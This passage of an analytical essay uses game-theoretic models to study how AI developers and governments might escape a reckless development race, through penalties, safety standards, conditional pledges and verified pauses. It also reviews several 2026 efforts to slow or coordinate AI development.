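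A developer that paused alone while its rivals raced would not necessarily refute either model, because it could have several reasons to pause. Its systems might be so unreliable that repairing them was in its commercial interest. It might fear lawsuits or a loss of customers, costs that fall on it alone. It might have a large enough lead to spare a few weeks. Or it might hope that others would follow, as a player with a slight lead does in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing. To tell these reasons apart, one would need to know how much the pause slowed the developer and whether it continued the pause after its rivals failed to respond.

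Leaders who refuse to slow down are equally hard to interpret. A president who says that the country must win may believe that racing is the dominant strategy, or may only expect the rival to race. In a game of chicken, a leader also has reason to sound committed to racing, to make the other side give way. Companies may have commercial motives. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI has opposed limits on the use of copyrighted material by arguing that they would hurt the United States in its race with China.

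Companies are moving fast, but that doesn't show that speed is in their interest. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares them to cities that each hurry to pull a wooden horse through the gates before their enemies can get one. The horses may contain treasure or enemy soldiers. A citizen who sees the other cities pulling can learn that they want a horse, but not what is inside it.

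The Trojan horse comparison is an argument against racing only if citizens can avoid the danger by leaving their own horse outside. If soldiers from any one horse would go on to sack every city, a city whose neighbours are all pulling theirs in may gain nothing by refusing. It would then matter whether the neighbours would stop if they knew that everyone else had stopped, and the city couldn't learn that by watching them pull.

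## What could move rivals to the cautious equilibrium

Rivals can leave the reckless equilibrium in two ways. A law or a contract can change their payoffs so that recklessness is no longer the best response to recklessness, which removes the reckless equilibrium. Alternatively, rivals can come to expect caution from each other while their payoffs stay the same. The second way is usually easier, but it works only if a cautious equilibrium already exists.

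In the original example, both equilibria exist when the damage D is between 3 and 10 times the prize V. No promise or inspection is enough to make rivals cautious when D is only twice V, because caution is not an equilibrium there. Better expectations can be enough when D is five times V, since a racer then needs to be only 43 percent confident that its rival will be cautious.

### Making recklessness pay less

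Penalties, a shared prize and a smaller advantage from speed all reduce the net gain from rushing. Let G be that gain as a fraction of the prize. In the original example it is 0.3. The first reckless racer adds 10 percentage points of risk and the second adds 3, so both outcomes are stable when

G/0.10 ≤ D/V ≤ G/0.03

Reducing G lowers both limits. At a ratio of 5, the reckless equilibrium disappears once G falls below 0.15. A smaller reduction leaves that equilibrium in place but makes it easier to escape, because each racer needs less confidence in the other. The table assumes a prize of 100 and a damage of 500.

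| Measure | Both outcomes stable when D/V is | Confidence needed | What would remove the reckless equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 to 10 | 43% | |
| Expected penalty of 10 for recklessness | 2 to 6.7 | 14% | A penalty above 15 |
| Winner gives the loser 10% of the prize | 2.4 to 8 | 26% | A share above 25% |
| Lone reckless racer wins 70% of the time, not 80% | 2 to 6.7 | 14% | A chance below 65% |

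With a damage of 200, the racers start in a prisoner's dilemma. An expected penalty between 10 and 24 turns the game into a stag hunt, where each racer still needs assurance that its rival will be cautious. Only an expected penalty above 24 makes caution the best choice whatever the rival does.

Liability penalizes a racer only after harm has occurred. Suppose each reckless racer owes compensation if a catastrophe happens. When both are reckless, each has a 15 percent chance of having to pay, so at a ratio of 5 the compensation must exceed 100, the whole value of the prize, to eliminate the reckless equilibrium. A company that would go bankrupt after paying 60 faces an expected penalty of only 9, so the reckless equilibrium remains, although the confidence needed falls to 18 percent. Fines for smaller accidents could avoid this problem. If reckless work caused a minor accident half the time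 and careful work never did, a fine of just over 30 would be enough.

The best-known proposal for sharing the prize is the Windfall Clause, under which developers promise to donate much of any extremely large profits from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds this promise to Armstrong and colleagues' model of teams that undercut each other's safety. In the earlier example, a leader with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5 could choose a safety level of at most 0.4. Suppose the winner donates half the prize, and every firm values a dollar donated by the winner 60 percent as much as a dollar of its own. The leader can then raise its safety level to 0.64. Its expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.51 despite the donation, and the runner-up's rises from 0.2 to 0.35. The promise has no effect on safety if the firms place no value on the causes that receive the money.

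In Gan's model of competing laboratories, arriving first also matters less if customers can easily switch to a later system. If a head start improved a laboratory's odds half as much as in the main example, three racing laboratories would put 8 percent of their computing power into capability research instead of 50, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 49 percent.

### Standards that work and standards that backfire

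A minimum safety standard forbids the most reckless choices. In the earlier tipping example, the lowest precaution a racer could choose was 0.1, and the tipping point was 0.25. A standard of 0.3 leads both racers to choose complete safety, because each can count on the other to stay above the tipping point. A standard of 0.2 only moves the reckless equilibrium from 0.1 to 0.2, which raises each racer's payoff there from −148 to −142, compared with 50 under complete safety. A regulator that is unsure of the tipping point should therefore err on the high side, since racers will want to take more precaution than the law requires once the standard is above the tipping point.

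A safety measure can also destroy the cautious equilibrium. Suppose that, in the original example, a new technique halves the risk each reckless racer adds without slowing anyone down. Both thresholds double, so the band moves from 3–10 to 6–20. A ratio of 5 now falls below the band, and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The technique raises the payoff for two reckless racers from −25 each to 7.5, but two cautious racers, who were getting 40 each, would abandon caution and also end up with 7.5. A rule that halved both the added risk and the gain from speed would leave the band unchanged.

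Gan finds a milder version of this effect. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and the laboratories kept racing at their original speed, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But the laboratories would respond by raising capability research from 50 to 61 percent of their computing power, so the risk would fall only to 66 percent.

### Why a temporary measure can last

Suppose a government imposes a penalty of 20 for recklessness when the damage is 500. Both racers become cautious, and neither has a reason to go back after the government lifts the penalty, because each gets 40 by staying cautious and 20 by rushing alone. When the damage is 200, the race is a prisoner's dilemma and the penalty has to be permanent. A penalty of 30 would make both racers cautious, but once it ended, each could get 56 by rushing alone instead of the 46 it gets from joint caution.

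Even in a stag hunt, the racers may not trust each other when the penalty ends. Each has seen the other act cautiously under compulsion, which is weak evidence of how it will act afterwards. In laboratory experiments, groups abandoned high effort as soon as it became costly again, whereas groups that had kept it up while it still cost them something mostly continued. This suggests lowering the penalty in stages. At a penalty of 10, recklessness is again stable if both racers expect it, so a racer that stays cautious shows its rival that it expects caution in return.

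The measure must also not end at a time when the cautious equilibrium doesn't exist. For example, if the prize doubles while the damage stays at 500, the ratio falls to 2.5 and that equilibrium disappears.

### Pledges that wait for others

A racer that promises to be cautious whatever happens exposes itself to a reckless rival. It can avoid this by signing an assurance contract, a promise that takes effect only when enough others have made it too. Signing can help a racer but cannot hurt it. With a damage of 500, two racers that both sign get 40 each. If only one signs, the promise does not take effect and both get −25, as they would have without it.

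*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* proposes that the winner be required to donate only if all its competitors have signed the clause, so a firm need only compare everyone joining with nobody joining. In the model, firms have more reason to join when the race is more dangerous, and they rarely want to withdraw after learning how capable their rivals are. The paper acknowledges that a firm with enormous profits might gain the power to obstruct the courts that are supposed to enforce its commitment.

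A conditional pledge to be cautious needs less enforcement in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma, because a signatory that expects the others to keep their word wants to keep its own. The number of signatures needed for the pledge to take effect must be chosen carefully. In the earlier example of five racers, three cautious racers were enough to lead the others to be cautious too. Requiring all five signatures would let any one developer block the pledge, and requiring only two could leave both signatories cautious while the others stayed reckless.

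### What a promise of caution proves

Robert Aumann's *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990) raises the best-known objection to relying on promises. Suppose a racer announces that it will be cautious. If it plans to be reckless, it gets 20 if its rival is cautious and −25 if its rival is reckless, so it gains 45 if the announcement makes its rival cautious. If it plans to be cautious, it gets 40 if its rival is cautious and −40 if its rival is reckless, so it also wants a cautious rival. The racer would make the announcement in either case, so its rival learns nothing from it.

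The objection applies at every damage-to-prize ratio in the simple model, because a reckless racer is always more likely to win, and less likely to suffer a catastrophe, if its rival is cautious. But it doesn't apply to every stag hunt. Skyrms's hare hunter and Conitzer's reckless player get the same payoff whatever the other player does, so neither would gain by lying.

Aumann's argument assumes that a racer has already decided to be reckless when it chooses what to say. If a racer instead promises caution first and decides afterwards, it has a reason to keep a promise it thinks its rival believed. It expects that rival to be cautious, so caution will bring it 40 and recklessness only 20. It will keep the promise as long as it is at least 43 percent confident that the rival believed it. In the experiments described earlier, people who sent their message before acting mostly reached the better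 equilibrium.

This reply assumes the racer is in a stag hunt. A racer that values the prize more, with a ratio of 2, would get 56 by betraying a rival that believed it and 46 by keeping its word. It would make the same promise, so its rival could not tell the two kinds of racer apart.

A racer can make its intention to be cautious more credible by giving something up. Suppose it visibly sacrifices 50 before the race. It could then get at most −30 by being reckless, which is worse than the −25 it would have got by joining a reckless race without the sacrifice. It could still get −10 by being cautious, so a rival that works this out will conclude that the racer means to be cautious. But half the prize is a lot to give up to send this signal. It would be better to give up something that matters little to a cautious racer and a great deal to a reckless one, such as the ability to keep unreleased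 systems secret.

### Going first, and going step by step

A racer can give a rival reason to be cautious by making its own caution visible and irreversible, so that the rival need not rely on a promise. At a ratio of 5, a rival that sees such caution gets 40 by matching it and 20 by rushing, so it follows. If the rival rushes regardless, the first racer gets −40 instead of the −25 it would have got by rushing too. It therefore risks 15 for the chance to gain 65, which is worthwhile if the rival is at least 19 percent likely to follow. At a ratio of 4, the threshold is 26 percent.

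Small reciprocal steps reduce the risk further. Suppose a racer becomes cautious in ten stages, each exposing it to a tenth of the loss, and turns back if the rival fails to match a stage. The first stage then risks only 1.5, and is worth taking if there is at least a 2.3 percent chance that the rival will match all ten.

A small increase in precaution does not always give a rival reason to match it. In the tipping example, a racer that raises its precaution from 0.1 to 0.2 is still below the tipping point of 0.25, so its rival has no immediate reason to follow and will do so only if it expects more steps. Each side must also be able to see the other's steps, and a small change in precaution is harder to see than a complete halt.

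*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States might credibly commit to restraint on its own. It suggests writing principles about sovereignty into the specifications that govern its AI systems' behavior. If rivals believed such a commitment, they would have less to fear from defeat, which would lower V as well as change their expectations. But according to the paper, current training methods sometimes fail to make systems follow their specifications, and countries cannot yet reliably prove to one another that their systems do so.

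*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much a leading country could reduce the risk of catastrophe by pausing alone. The follower is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch up if the leader paused, because it learns mostly from the leader and has less left to copy as it gets closer. The estimated probability of catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race, 29 percent if the leader alone pauses for 12 months and continues its safety research, and 27 percent if both pause for 12 months. The leader would lose its lead if it paused alone for longer than that, while a joint pause of 24 months would reduce the probability to 7 percent.

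These figures assume that the danger from both countries ends when the first one finishes development, perhaps because its AI can then protect everyone. If each country remained dangerous until it had finished, the risk after a joint 24-month pause would be 79 percent.

The timing of one-sided restraint also matters. In the same model, a cap on the monthly risk from the leader's own systems reduces the danger they create from 75 to 65 percent if there is no follower. If a follower is racing too, the cap raises the total risk from 80 to 97 percent, because it slows the leader late in the race, when systems are most dangerous and the follower can catch up.

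### Verified restraint between countries

Gan also asks when two countries would accept a verified pause and keep to it. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that advances secretly and escapes detection gets 3.2, and its rival gets 0.6. Without inspection, this is a prisoner's dilemma. If inspectors discover a secret advance in time, the other country restarts and both get 1. A country therefore prefers to comply if the chance of being caught in time is at least 32 percent.

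Inspection thus creates a cautious equilibrium but does not remove the reckless one, since a country that expects its rival to cheat still does better by cheating too. Even with inspectors, each country has to expect the other to comply. Abraham and colleagues likewise argue that the United States and China would need common knowledge of the danger as well as a way to verify each other's commitments.

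Each country will also accept inspections only if their burden is no greater than the 1.5 it gains from a joint pause. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the later a country cheats, the faster it catches up. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start, 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. This leaves less time to respond, so inspections must become more intensive, and after 18.9 months their burden exceeds the gain from the pause.

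| Change to the example | How long the pause can last |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 months |
| Inspections cost twice as much | It cannot start |
| Verified safety research that matches the leader's | 25.5 months |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | It cannot start |

The last row is the most worrying for the United States and China if their race is close. A follower with equal computing power would catch up in 4.4 months, and the cost of inspections would have to fall by over a third before a pause could begin.

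Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, and the dates are very sensitive to them. If the payoffs reflect the 75 percent risk of catastrophe that Gan assumes for a full-speed race, a pause is sustainable only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a new race would be so deadly that a country would not resume racing even after catching its rival cheating, so its threat to do so is not credible. If the risk is 25 percent, the pause is sustainable only until month 0.1. The minimum level of inspection deters cheating but does not reliably stop it, since a country that did cheat would still succeed 68 percent of the time.

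The role of inspectors depends on the assumption that the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. In Gan's example, a country that advances alone faces a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. If that risk were above 34 percent and the other numbers stayed the same, the payoff from cheating would fall below 2.5 and the countries would be in a stag hunt. Inspectors would then have to reassure each country about the other, but not deter either from cheating.

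### The attempts of 2026

Four attempts to slow or steer the race were under way by December 2026. According to the latest reports, from November, none of them limits how fast anyone may develop AI.

"Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 statement, has 1,386 signatories from frontier AI companies. As Fudenberg and Koh describe it, the statement urges the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development. The signatories ask for verification, which could sustain a cautious equilibrium, but the statement itself doesn't change any company's payoffs or bind any company to slow down. It may still affect expectations, because a chief executive who knows that many of a competitor's staff want a slower pace has some reason to think the competitor would keep to one.

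In September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. As ANI (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*, the essay proposes three steps: outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would match it. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed the essay.

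Aumann's objection applies to the endorsements, since a company that hoped to overtake cautious rivals would have given them too. The evaluators are more promising. They make secrecy harder, which hurts a reckless company more than a cautious one, and Altman's reply is an example of a rival matching a small step. Fudenberg and Koh use embedded evaluators as their example of how firms could reveal internal progress before deployment, which makes secret acceleration less profitable. But that works only if the evaluators tell competitors how fast a company is developing its systems. If they report only on whether a system is safe, each company still has to guess the other's speed. The two pledges also leave out the other developers, and neither company made a similar commitment to the second step.

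The White House Accord followed on September 29. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it, and Gan reports that it commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits. It covers more of the leading American companies than the evaluator pledges do. If the audits held every signatory to a level of precaution above the tipping point, they could in principle remove the reckless equilibrium, but Gan reports that the accord sets no penalties for companies that fall short. The audits could still lead competitors to expect more caution from each other if they learned the results. The accord does not limit speed, so Gan expects no slowdown.

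The US–China dialogue is the only one of the four that includes both governments. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements after the September summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. Both governments announced regular exchanges on the technology's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. Washington's statement calls the exchanges a dialogue on "super intelligence", while Beijing's calls them a dialogue on AI. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek news report, says that the two leaders agreed to use the American term. It adds that the White House gave no starting date for the channel and did not specify which incidents it would cover or what information the two sides would share.

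The talks had begun by November, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He said the incident channel was still being set up.

The experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect limited results. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to share. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. He says China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up.

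The earlier models suggest one way an incident channel could help. If both governments receive the same accident reports, the danger becomes common knowledge between them, which can make caution possible where private knowledge would not. But the governments can learn little from these reports about how careful the other side is being now. To judge that, they would need the dialogue to cover precautions too, as Bessent's exchange of testing practices might.

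### Objections

The ratio of damage to prize determines the strength of a common objection to joint restraint, that one party could cheat without being found out. At a ratio of 5, a racer can put the chance of a secret defection as high as 57 percent and still do best by being cautious, while at 3.2 even a 10 percent chance is too much. The objection is therefore decisive against an agreement that barely satisfies the racers' interests but much weaker when they see great danger, so anyone who demands perfect verification is in effect assuming that the ratio is low.

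New entrants are harder to deal with because they may not have signed any agreement. In the example of five racers, caution remained the best choice beside one reckless rival but not beside two, so a second newcomer that ignored an agreement would bring it down. In Gan's main model, entry also makes the existing racers less careful. Laboratories put 11 percent of their computing power into capability research when there are two of them, 50 percent when there are three, and 95 percent, the model's maximum, when there are four. The probability of catastrophe rises from 53 percent with two laboratories to 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four.

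These figures seem to support keeping newcomers out, which worries people who suspect the incumbents' motives. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics, including the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, who warn that government intervention could mainly protect existing firms and their profits. The suspicion is reasonable, since a company would welcome a costly licence requirement if it already held the licence and its challengers did not. A rule that slowed the incumbents themselves would be harder to explain as a way of protecting them, although they could still benefit if it kept their prices high.

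A joint slowdown in AI development could look like an agreement among competitors to restrict output, which American antitrust law forbids. The resemblance is also economic, because the common pace that Gan calculates maximises the laboratories' joint payoff and leaves out what customers lose by waiting. A law that set the pace would remove the need for a private agreement, and an antitrust exemption limited to safety would permit one. Without such measures, competition authorities may treat even a public statement such as "we will slow down if others do" as an invitation to collude.

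The most basic objection is that the race may not be a stag hunt. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models it as a prisoner's dilemma in which each country's security is its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A country that pauses while its rival continues becomes less secure, so both cut safety to the minimum. The paper argues that strategic defeat is a more immediate danger than misalignment, and its formula leaves out catastrophe, in effect setting D at zero. That assumption guarantees a prisoner's dilemma, so the model cannot show that the real race is one. It may still describe how some governments think, and a government that ignores D will behave as the model predicts even if ignoring D is a mistake.

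At a ratio of 5, a government that commits to caution loses 15 if its rival rushes anyway. If it instead mistakes a stag hunt for a prisoner's dilemma, it stays in a race that leaves it 65 worse off than joint caution. Those who think defeat would be nearly as bad as catastrophe would reject these numbers, and on their own estimate of the stakes they would be right to rush. But a pledge that takes effect only once the rival has signed and inspectors are in place greatly reduces the first loss and could still prevent the second.
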